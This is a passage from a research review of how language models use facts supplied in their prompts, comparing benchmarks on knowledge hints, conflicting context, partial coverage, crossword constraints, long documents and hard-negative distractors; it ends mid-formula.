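In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,564 mathematics problems into ten levels of difficulty and supplied the facts, definitions and theorems needed to solve each one. For example, one problem asks for the whole number *n* that satisfies 133⁵ + 110⁵ + 84⁵ + 27⁵ = n⁵, and the supplied knowledge includes two theorems about remainders. The team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions they had trained further by rewarding correct answers. The extra training made the model better at using the supplied knowledge in its reasoning, which raised its scores across a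 range of tasks. This fits the idea that stronger models gain more from supplied facts.

However, the knowledge supplied for such a problem also hints at the method, unlike a fact in a knowledge crossword. GPT-4.1 took this knowledge from the reference solution, so the names of the theorems suggest how to solve the problem, and choosing a method may be most of the difficulty in a hard one. Yet an outline of the steps to follow lowered scores on the hardest benchmarks, though less for the trained models than for the base model.

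*Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026) found an uneven pattern across difficulty levels when it supplied definitions from OpenMath, a public collection of formally defined mathematical concepts, for 500 mathematics problems at five levels. The larger models benefited most consistently at levels 3 and 4. At level 1, where models already scored near the maximum, the definitions helped the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 a great deal in one setting and clearly hurt the 2-billion-parameter version. Only 43 of the 500 problems were at that level, so chance may explain part of these changes. The paper suggests that definitions help most when a problem is hard enough to need them but not so complex that the model cannot process them.

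Studies also disagree on whether stronger models gain more in general. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested models on questions about an industrial plant and found that putting the plant's structured knowledge in the prompt raised scores by a similar amount at every model size. With that text, a 9-billion-parameter model outscored the largest model without it. The paper notes that earlier studies variously found that small models gained most, that medium-sized models gained most, or that small models could not use retrieved text. It suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how each study supplied the facts. Small models have more room to improve, but *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they are also worse at using a relevant hint, and which effect is larger could easily vary by task. Neither study reports gains by level of difficulty.

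### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varies difficulty while holding everything else constant. A better experiment would start from one set of fact networks and make several versions of each problem, changing only the options, only the number of blanks or only the number of details. The existing hard set covers only 359 of the 873 networks, so even scoring the easy and medium problems on just those 359 would be an improvement.

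The experiment would also need to control for what models already know. Replacing every name in a network with an invented one would do this, since no model could have learned the facts in training. Without the facts, models would then score at chance at every difficulty level, and with the facts, their scores would differ between levels only because of how well they used them. Running the same problems with the real names would show how much stored knowledge adds.

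The supplied facts should leave the model to work out the answer, unlike the oracle facts in Knowledge Crosswords, which state it outright. The prompt could list which constraints each option satisfies, in separate sentences and in random order. Every sentence would be relevant, but the model would still have to compare the options to find the one that satisfies all the constraints. Several models of different strengths should answer each problem several times, and the results should include partial credit so that errors that compound across blanks aren't mistaken for a failure to combine facts.

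If missing facts are the main obstacle, partial credit with the invented names should stay nearly level as the problems get harder. If combining facts is the main obstacle, partial credit should fall, especially where blanks constrain one another. Results so far suggest that it will stay fairly level for the strongest models and fall for small ones.

The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gains at two difficulty levels requires up to about 800 problems per level if a model answers each problem once in each condition. Comparing the same problems across conditions and averaging several attempts at each would reduce that number.

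## When models use supplied facts and when they ignore them

A true and relevant fact in the prompt does not always raise a model's score. In the Dick Powell problem, the triple about Joan Blondell's marriage to Powell could fail to help for four reasons:

- The model already knew of the marriage.
- The model learned something contrary in training, for example that June Allyson was Powell's only wife, and keeps to it.
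- The model overlooks the triple among the 23 others in the prompt.
- The model picks out the triple but fails to connect it with the cast of the film.

Prior knowledge is easy to detect because the model solves the problem without being given any facts. In the other cases, the answer stays wrong even with the facts, so the accuracy gain from supplying them cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Experiments that change what the model reads, or when it reads it, can distinguish them better.

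### Hints inserted into wrong solutions

In September 2026 a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested what models do with a useful fact that arrives halfway through a failing solution. The study, *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, covers eight open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Five are Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three are Google's Gemma 4 models. The problems were 93 from recent mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options. The experiment had four steps:

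1. Each model tried each problem 16 times. The team kept the problems that the model solved in between a quarter and three quarters of its attempts.
2. They took wrong solutions and cut them off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through.
3. At the cut they inserted a relevant hint, an unrelated hint, a prompt to reconsider, or nothing.
4. The model finished the solution eight times from that point, and the team counted how often it reached the right answer.

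DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the relevant hints. It solved each problem first and had instructions not to reveal the answer. Science hints mostly supplied a missing piece of knowledge, while mathematics hints described an approach. The unrelated hints came from other problems, so they had the same form but no useful content. The prompts to reconsider were phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check."

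The team then sorted the cut-off points by how the model did when they inserted nothing. If at least one of the eight continuations was right, they called the point an execution bottleneck, since the model could reach the answer but not reliably. If all eight were wrong, they called it a knowledge bottleneck.

At knowledge bottlenecks, relevant hints raised the success rate far more than prompts to reconsider, which helped a little. Unrelated hints hardly helped, so the benefit came from the hint's content, not from the interruption or the extra text. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics. In a separate test, the team compared solutions that continued after a word such as "wait" or "maybe" with solutions in which they had banned such words. Reconsidering mostly helped when the model could already reach a right answer. Small models also reconsidered often,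 but benefited less.

Two examples come from a later part of the study, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, queried a stronger one for the fact it needed. In one, a patient with a mechanical heart valve has anaemia and a new heart murmur, and the question asks for the next step. Qwen3-4B failed in all eight continuations. It succeeded in seven of eight once the prompt included the fact that a leak around such a valve often destroys red blood cells, although the added text did not mention the right test. In the other, the model used the wrong area in the formula for air resistance. Adding the correct formula to the prompt raised its success from two of eight to eight of eight.

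The team's rule classed the air resistance problem as an execution bottleneck, even though the model lacked a formula. The label "knowledge bottleneck" is also a little misleading. The model had solved each of these problems in at least a quarter of its attempts, so it probably had the knowledge in its weights but could not recall it from the point its failed solution had reached. The team accept this and define the term by what a model can reliably recall.

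Eight continuations are also a small sample, since a model with a 5% chance of success from some point would fail all eight times about two-thirds of the time. When the team drew 64 continuations from each of 160 points, 28 of the 76 points with no success in the first eight had at least one among all 64. Relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to reconsider at those 28 points, so the main result holds.

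Larger models made better use of the hints. The largest model in each family gained more than the next smaller one on the problems they shared. Its overall benefit seemed smaller only because it had been left with different problems. This fits the Knowledge Crosswords scores on hard problems, where the same passage helped GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5.

Using outside facts is partly a learned skill. The team trained Qwen3-4B to ask short questions of stronger models that could not see the problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. Letting the untrained model ask questions raised the share only to 24.4%. Adding a reply to the prompt with thinking off raised accuracy only from 10.2% to 12.2%, so the replies did not simply contain the answers.

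### Facts that contradict what a model learned

Most experiments since 2024 have found that when supplied facts contradict what models learned in training, models give up their own answers too easily rather than ignoring those facts.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, questioned six models to find facts that each one knew. They then gave the model a text that contradicted the fact, was unrelated to it, or supplied the other fact needed to answer a two-step question, and told it to combine the text with its own knowledge. When the text contradicted the fact, few models other than OpenAI's o1 kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases.

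The two-step questions are the closest to a structured fill-in task, where a prompt often supplies some of the facts and leaves the rest to the model. In the paper's example, the text says that an invented person, Z-man, was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. On questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 24% of the time with no text, 63% with one of the two facts, and under 1% with both. GPT-4o's rates were 36%, 60% and 8%. Only o1 answered "unknown" less often with one fact than with none. Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers that Llama got wrong only when the text was supplied, and in 93.5% of them it had relied on the text and the answer options instead of its own knowledge.

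These models are old, but newer ones also defer to the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer in the prompt. In one condition, the sentence came with the question. In another, the model had already answered the question in the previous turn. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third with the most.

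| Model | Sentence with question, obscure | Sentence with question, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
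| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The wording of the instruction had the largest effect. Models instructed to use only the document followed the false sentence essentially every time. Most models were less likely to follow it if they had already answered, especially on famous facts.

These percentages overstate how often a false sentence displaced real knowledge. Without any added sentence, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions there was no correct answer to displace.

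Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided this problem by keeping only questions that all five of their models reliably got right without help. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A language model wrote documents supporting a wrong answer on topics in health, economics and psychology. In multiple-choice tests the models mostly chose the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Responses that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. When the models wrote texts for realistic tasks, they flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

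In the benchmarks covered so far, nearly all the supplied facts are true, so deferring to the prompt raises the score. Beliefs that contradict the supplied facts are therefore unlikely to explain many of the problems that models still fail when given those facts. Such beliefs may matter more when a model writes down a guess before it reaches the relevant fact, since most of the models were more resistant to contradicting facts after they had already answered.

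### Prompts that cover only part of the question

A search often finds the facts for some blanks and not for others. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a small pilot on such cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question had three parts, and the supplied material covered one, two or all of them. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Some versions of the material leave out the answer to the second part but make it tempting to infer. Each model responded five times to each of the 30 cases.

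A second model judged each part of each response. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama now declined to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

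The errors that remained were mostly exaggerations. For example, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered the question on this with an unqualified "No". The judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, found exaggerations in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same responses, found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's labels agreed with the first judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the second on 22, so the exaggeration rates are uncertain. The drop in unsupported claims was large enough to hold under both judges.

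The judge counted any statement that went beyond the material as unsupported, so an unsupported claim may still be true. That standard is right for immigration advice, but in a fill-in task with one correct answer per blank, a model that fills a blank from memory may score higher than one that leaves it empty. An instruction that prevents invented claims also stops a model from using facts it learned in training, as in the Colin Kaepernick question and Canedo's test.

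### Letters from crossing words

In some tasks, the structure itself supplies information. In a crossword, each word filled in gives letters to the words that cross it. *CrossWordBench* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models trained in long reasoning and nine without that training. Each model received the clues and a grid of open and blocked squares as text, and was asked for all the words at once. On 100 small English puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate on words with more crossings, but the other models were not.

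Leng and colleagues also counted how often the two words at a crossing had the same letter there. OpenAI's o3-mini gave matching letters at 89.1% of crossings and GPT-4o at 28.8%, but the gap in correct words was smaller, at 58.7% against 41.0%. Comparing one model with and without thinking removes most other differences. On larger puzzles, thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of matching letters from 32.1% to 43.1% and its word score from 44.6% to 49.2%. Asking models in a follow-up message to revisit their answers did not help, much like the prompts to reconsider in the KAIST experiment.

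A word cannot have more crossings than letters, so words with many crossings tend to be longer. This weakens the comparison by number of crossings, because length may make a word easier or harder to guess for other reasons.

Models without long reasoning can use letters from crossing answers when they are given the correct ones. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) gave models single *New York Times* clues with some of the answer's letters filled in.

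| Model | No letters | 25% of letters | 50% of letters | Gain from half the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 12.0% | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.8% | 19.7% | 24.7% | 8.9 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.2% | 31.8% | 45.3% | 18.1 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2% | 60.0% | 75.8% | 34.6 points |

The strongest model gained most, as in the KAIST experiment. In a full puzzle, the letters come from the model's own answers, so a wrong answer misleads it about the next word. A solver has to notice when two words conflict and give up one of them. Saha and colleagues left this to a program, which asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers, discarded those that did not fit together, and asked again with the remaining letters filled in. Together, the program and model reached 93% accuracy on 100 Monday puzzles and completed 48 without an error. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently use the letters,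 but it might not have backtracked without the program.

### New knowledge in a long prompt

CL-bench tests models on unfamiliar information, with everything they need in the prompt and almost none of it in the weights. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 texts averaging 10,400 tokens. Some describe things that do not exist, such as the laws of a fictional country, some alter real material, and others cover very new or specialised subjects. The texts come with 1,899 tasks, and a model solves a task only if a second model judges that the answer meets all the task's criteria, about 17 on average.

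Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the texts, so nearly all of its score came from having them. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up with everyday material such as four months of bank statements, also reports scores near zero when the material is missing. The ten models date from 2025, so their scores do not describe today's strongest models.

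The strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model that independently meets each of a task's 17 criteria 92% of the time would solve only about 24% of such tasks. GPT-5.1's score is therefore consistent with getting most details right and missing one or two per task.

Dou and colleagues also found that, depending on the model, 55–66% of failures involved ignoring something in the text and 60–66% involved misusing something in it. Many failures involved both. Stronger models ignored less of the text but misused it about as often as weaker ones. In one task, the text is the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user wants to skip the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination, all of which were in the prompt.

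More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1 from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. All models did worse on longer inputs. Tasks that require finding a pattern in data averaged 11.8% and were harder than those that require applying a stated rule.

Missing information does not explain these failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the 17,502 CL-bench requirements it examined to the task or the text, most of them to an explicit statement. Another 0.4% could not have come from either, and the rest were too short to judge. Twelve existing methods for helping models use long prompts brought little improvement. CL-bench does not show whether a model never noticed a fact or noticed it and forgot to apply it, but together these causes account for most of the failures.

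### Facts the model lists itself

Since models rely heavily on the prompt, an easy way to add facts to it is to have the model write them. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, asked three medium-sized models to list relevant information before answering questions. In one version, the model answered in the same conversation, and in another, a new instance of the model received the list as if the user had written it. The table shows average accuracy on 500 questions from each of three general-knowledge question sets.

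| Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 76.9% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| List facts, answer in the same conversation | 74.5% | 74.5% | 83.1% |
| List facts, pass them to a fresh copy | 77.7% | 76.4% | 88.3% |

When the model listed facts in the same conversation, its score fell on two of the three sets. When a fresh copy of the model received the list, it scored 0.7 to 3.7 points higher than direct answers on all three, a much smaller gain than outside facts gave on other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues think the fresh copy does better because training has taught these models to follow information from the user.

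A list of facts that a model writes for itself cannot contain facts missing from its weights, and it may include false ones. Text from another language model included false facts and lowered BERT's scores. Such a list seems mainly useful for keeping the model from ignoring facts in its weights when the prompt contains other text. When Cheng and colleagues put irrelevant passages in the prompt, GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 50.4% of questions about facts in its weights. When they told it to write down its own knowledge first, the share fell to 0.5%.

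## What hard negative distractors do to the gain

Models rely heavily on whatever the prompt contains, so unhelpful text beside a useful fact can undo some of the accuracy gain from that fact.

### Confounding triples in Knowledge Crosswords

To measure how much the extra triples in the noisy passage lowered GPT-3.5's score in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, we subtract its score with that passage from its oracle score. For zero-shot prompts, the table gives this difference in percentage points and the share of the oracle gain that the model kept.

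| Problems | Cost, full credit | Recovered share, full credit | Cost, partial credit | Recovered share, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 92% | 1.5 | 91% |
| Medium | 3.2 | 91% | 1.7 | 89% |
| Hard | 26.8 | 53% | 13.9 | 60% |

The extra triples reduced GPT-3.5's gain only slightly on easy and medium problems, but they removed almost half of its possible gain on hard ones. The loss also depends on the prompt. With Verify-All, GPT-3.5 scored 64.6% on hard problems, 17.6 points below the oracle score.

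GPT-4 lost much less. It has no oracle score, but it solved 94.2% of the hard problems with Staged Prompting and the noisy passage. Even if it would have solved all of them with oracle facts, the extra triples lowered its score by at most 5.8 points, and it kept at least 91% of the gain.

The confounding triples alone do not explain the whole 26.8-point drop, because the hard problems also have closer wrong options. With no extra triples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's oracle score fell 14.5 points from easy to hard problems, so closer options lower accuracy by themselves. On easy problems, adding the triples lowered the score by 3.0 points. With both closer options and extra triples, the score fell from 96.7% to 55.4%, a drop of 41.3 points, which is about 24 more than the two separate drops combined.

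The Dick Powell problem suggests a reason for the 24-point difference. The passage lists both wrong options, Pleshette and Garner, in the film's cast, so a true fact supports each one. If the wrong options were unrelated actors, as they often are on easy problems, the cast triples would support none of them. Hard options and extra triples do most of their harm in combination, and the published scores cannot separate their effects. Testing hard options with extra triples about unrelated people would help separate them. The easy set also includes many networks that the hard set lacks, so part of the difference may come from the different mix of problems.

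### The number of distractors

Gao and colleagues varied the mixture of passages much more finely. Each of their prompts had one passage with the answer among distractor passages of 100 to 150 tokens. They fixed the total length, at between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and changed what share of the distractors were hard, filling the rest of the space with easy or random passages. Four models answered 200 questions from each of four question sets in every setting. These are the scores on one set, Natural Questions, in prompts of 128,000 tokens with easy passages as the filler:

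| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of the loss from the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard distractor did equal harm, the first 10% would account for a tenth of the loss. Here it accounted for at least half. (The paper's text credits the 58% to Qwen2.5 7B, but its own scores give that figure for Llama 3.1 8B.)

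However, 10% of a 128,000-token prompt is about 100 passages, while Xia's search setup gave the model three. About ten hard passages, or roughly 1% of the distractors, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-Next 80B. With 200 questions, those drops are too small to distinguish from chance. Only the 1-billion-parameter model had a large drop, of 20.5 points.

Prompts of 4,000 tokens hold around 30 distractors. When all of them were hard, the four models lost 5 to 18.5 points on the same questions, and no more than a third of that loss came from making the first 10% hard. The sharp early drop seems to occur mainly in very long prompts.

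Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested far fewer distractors, using a version of nanochat with 1.9 billion parameters. The model's training data are public, so they could limit the test to questions whose answers appear in those data. They gave the model a 200-word passage with the answer and up to four 200-word distractors, taken from the top-ranked search results that did not contain the answer. The scores are again for Natural Questions, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

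| In the prompt | Accuracy | Gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.6% | – | – |
| One distractor | 19.4% | −3.2 points | −12% |
| Answer passage | 49.2% | 26.6 points | 100% |
| Answer passage and one distractor | 44.7% | 22.1 points | 83% |
| Answer passage and four distractors | 37.8% | 15.2 points | 57% |

Four short distractors removed more than two fifths of the gain. In the last two rows, the answer passage came first, farthest from the question. The model did best when the answer passage came right before the question and worst when it lay between distractors. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about current models, but the study is one of the few that measured everything needed to calculate the recovered share.

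### Similar text and longer text

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, and length may lower accuracy whatever the text is about. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of length from that of content. They gave each model 270 human-written questions about long documents, with the source document alone or with two or four distractors. Topical distractors shared the source's subject but did not contain the answer. Random distractors were topical distractors for other questions, so the two kinds were similar in length and origin.

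| Model | Source alone | 2 topical | 2 random | 4 topical | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini scored 3.0 points lower with two topical documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time when the two-document and four-document results are pooled. Random documents barely affected GPT-5 mini. Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 points with four topical documents, but it scored slightly higher with two topical documents than with two random ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash shows no clear pattern.

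The effects are small for prompts that typically exceeded 250,000 characters, and each score comes from a single run. The prompts with topical documents were also longer, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four, so length may explain part of GPT-5 mini's gap.

Length mattered more for the older and smaller models that Gao and colleagues tested. They started with a prompt of 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the distractors were hard, and removed hard passages step by step. In a second test, they started with 20% hard distractors and removed random passages. Until the prompts had shrunk to 47,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B improved by nearly the same amount in both tests, so most of the benefit came from having less text. Removing hard passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when 3% of the remaining distractors were hard in the first test and 97% in the second.

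This matters for systems that filter search results before passing them to a model. If accuracy rises after filtering, the developer may credit the filter's selection when any cut of the same size would have worked about as well.

### Reasoning models

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that long reasoning did not help models ignore distractors. They ran seven reasoning models on 11 test sets, with 2,766 examples in each condition. To each problem they added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a hard negative that a language model had written for that question.

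With hard negatives, average scores fell by 30% to 44% for six of the seven models and by 81% for the seventh, which has 8 billion parameters. These are relative falls in the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The seventh model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and the arithmetic mean of its 11 scores fell by only 45%.

Results on individual tests are more informative. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue require a model to link several facts from documents, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The table shows scores without distractors and with hard negatives.

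| Model | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% → 33.0% | 87.3% → 37.4% | 87.7% → 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% → 72.4% | 85.0% → 64.3% | 93.0% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 67.2% | 76.0% → 41.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.0% → 28.0% | 75.0% → 22.2% | 56.0% → 45.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best scores on both document tests without distractors, but adding distractors lowered its score by about 50 points on each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 5 points on one and 21 on the other. Accuracy without distractors is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles them.

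The hard negatives here may also be harder to handle than those in Knowledge Crosswords. A language model invented them, so they probably contain false statements, whereas the confounding triples in Knowledge Crosswords are all true. When a prompt contains false statements, a model has to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones as well as find the relevant ones.

With distractors in the prompt, accuracy fell as the models wrote longer reasoning. Tools such as a search program and a calculator raised the models' scores on clean problems but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that models working in several steps mistake a distractor for evidence early on and carry the error forward.

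They also tried to make Qwen3-4B more resistant. Its average score with hard negatives started at 24.6%:

- Changing the prompt raised it to 25.0%.
- Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it to 16.7%.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised it to 31.5%.
- Adding a second reward, for picking out the helpful information while reasoning, raised it to 33.4%.

The second reward helped only a little on the document tests, raising the model's MultihopRAG score from 29.0% to 32.0% and its MuSiQue score from 17.5% to 20.5%. Before any of this training, the model had scored 73.8% and 60.4% on the same tests when a random document replaced the hard negative, so the training recovered only a small part of the loss.

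### Missing pages and extra pages

A search may miss a passage that the model needs, or it may find the passage and return unhelpful ones with it. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish these cases because annotators marked the pages that support each answer. The benchmark has 15,000 human-written questions about 5,859 PDF documents. Nine models answered 1,452 test questions under four conditions. The table shows five of the models, with recovered shares calculated from the published scores.

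| Model | No document | Marked pages | Three retrieved pages | Whole document | Recovered share, retrieved pages | Recovered share, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 87% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 76% | 70% |
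| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% | 68% | 59% |

The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, although the marked pages make up a median of only 1.7% of a document. The two Gemini models, which date from 2025, did worse with the whole document. Over a quarter of the questions are about charts in one-page documents, where every condition that includes a document shows the same page, so the recovered shares are somewhat inflated.

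Sourati and colleagues then split the other questions by whether the three retrieved pages included every marked page. On the 886 questions where they did, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra came within 1.9 to 4.2 points of their scores with the marked pages alone. On the 153 where at least one marked page was missing, the same models scored 35 to 39 points below their scores with the marked pages alone. These models lost accuracy mainly because evidence was missing, and the extra pages did little harm.

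For the Gemini models, the extra pages were the main problem. Even when the search found every marked page, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The loss disappeared on one-page documents, which suggests that the extra pages caused it rather than a difference in prompts or image quality.

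For the strongest current models, leaving out a necessary page does about ten times as much harm as including a few unnecessary ones. This complicates the advice from Gao and colleagues, who recommend that developers put the precision of a search ahead of its completeness because a few hard distractors do so much damage. Their advice seems right for the small models they tested. However, the extra pages in this test came from an ordinary search of the same document, and pages chosen to mislead might do more harm.

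### Irrelevant text that raised accuracy

Some research from 2024 found that irrelevant text can help. Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) reported a benefit from one kind of noise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built on that study in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, putting several kinds of unhelpful text beside a passage with the answer. Each question had four options: the right answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets.

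| In the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 51.6% | 43.0% |
| Right passage | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Right passage and random words | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| Right passage and web links or code | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Right passage and off-topic text | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Right passage and topical text without the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Right passage and text supporting a false answer | 45.6% | 34.0% |

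The random words, such as "history transform cover managed that hand black", raised accuracy by 3.3 points in Llama 3 8B and 1.7 points in Qwen2 7B. Wu and colleagues report that harmless noise led to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and more confidence in the right passage. Topical text without the answer lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, and topical documents later had a similar effect on GPT-5 mini.

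Later experiments give little support for a general benefit:

- Two random documents left GPT-5 mini within half a point of its score with the source alone, and four lowered it slightly. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 scored a little lower with random documents than without.
- A single random document lowered the average scores of all seven reasoning models that Lee and colleagues tested, by 8% to 64%.
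- In prompts of 128,000 tokens with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5 7B answered 68.0% of the Natural Questions correctly when the filler was one repeated sentence and 44.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages.
- The made-up words that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put in front of questions changed average accuracy only slightly.

The benefit in 2024 may still have been real, since random words could conceivably give a model more computation before it answers, as filler text seemed to do in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. But a gain of one to three points in small models on short multiple-choice questions doesn't justify adding noise on purpose, because the same kind of text can do much more harm in a long prompt.

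### Why similar text does harm

Gao and colleagues trace the harm to attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model gives every token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion is exponential, so a token with a slightly higher score can take a much larger share. If a share *p* of the distractors is hard, the attention left for the right passage is

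attention on the right passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × a + p × b + c)

Here *a* is the weight the distractors would have if all were easy, *b* is the weight they would have if all were hard, and *c* is the weight of the question and instructions. All three are relative to the weight of the right passage.

Gao and colleagues measured these weights in the small group of attention heads (units that each distribute attention separately) that Llama 3.1 8B uses to look things up. On average, a token in a hard distractor had about 340 times the weight of one in an easy distractor. When 10% of the distractors are hard, they receive 34 / (34 + 0.9), or 97%, of the attention on distractors. Making the rest hard too causes little further loss, which fits the steep early drop in accuracy.

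The formula matches the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop. Taken literally, it implies that attention on the right passage falls by about 97% when a tenth of the distractors are hard, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 72.5%. Gao and colleagues also tried to exploit the mechanism by sharpening the model's attention, which gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share. This lowered accuracy at every level of hard distractors, perhaps because the model was trained with the normal setting.

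Some errors occur even when the model attends to the right passage. The Gemini models usually found the right page and then misread it. In Knowledge Crosswords, a model may also read every triple correctly and still answer wrongly, because it can reject a confounding triple only by checking the other constraints. When the passage contains only the right triples, the model can look up each answer without comparing candidates. Part of the accuracy lost to distractors on hard problems therefore comes from a failure to combine facts, which shows up only when the prompt contains more than one plausible candidate.

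### When noisy facts are worse than none

A passage full of distractors can still be better than no passage if it usually contains the right fact. Let *c* be the score with no passage, *d* the score when the search returns only distractors, and *h* the score when it returns the right passage with distractors. If the search finds the right passage in a share *r* of cases, supplied facts raise the average score when

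r > (c − d) / (h − d)

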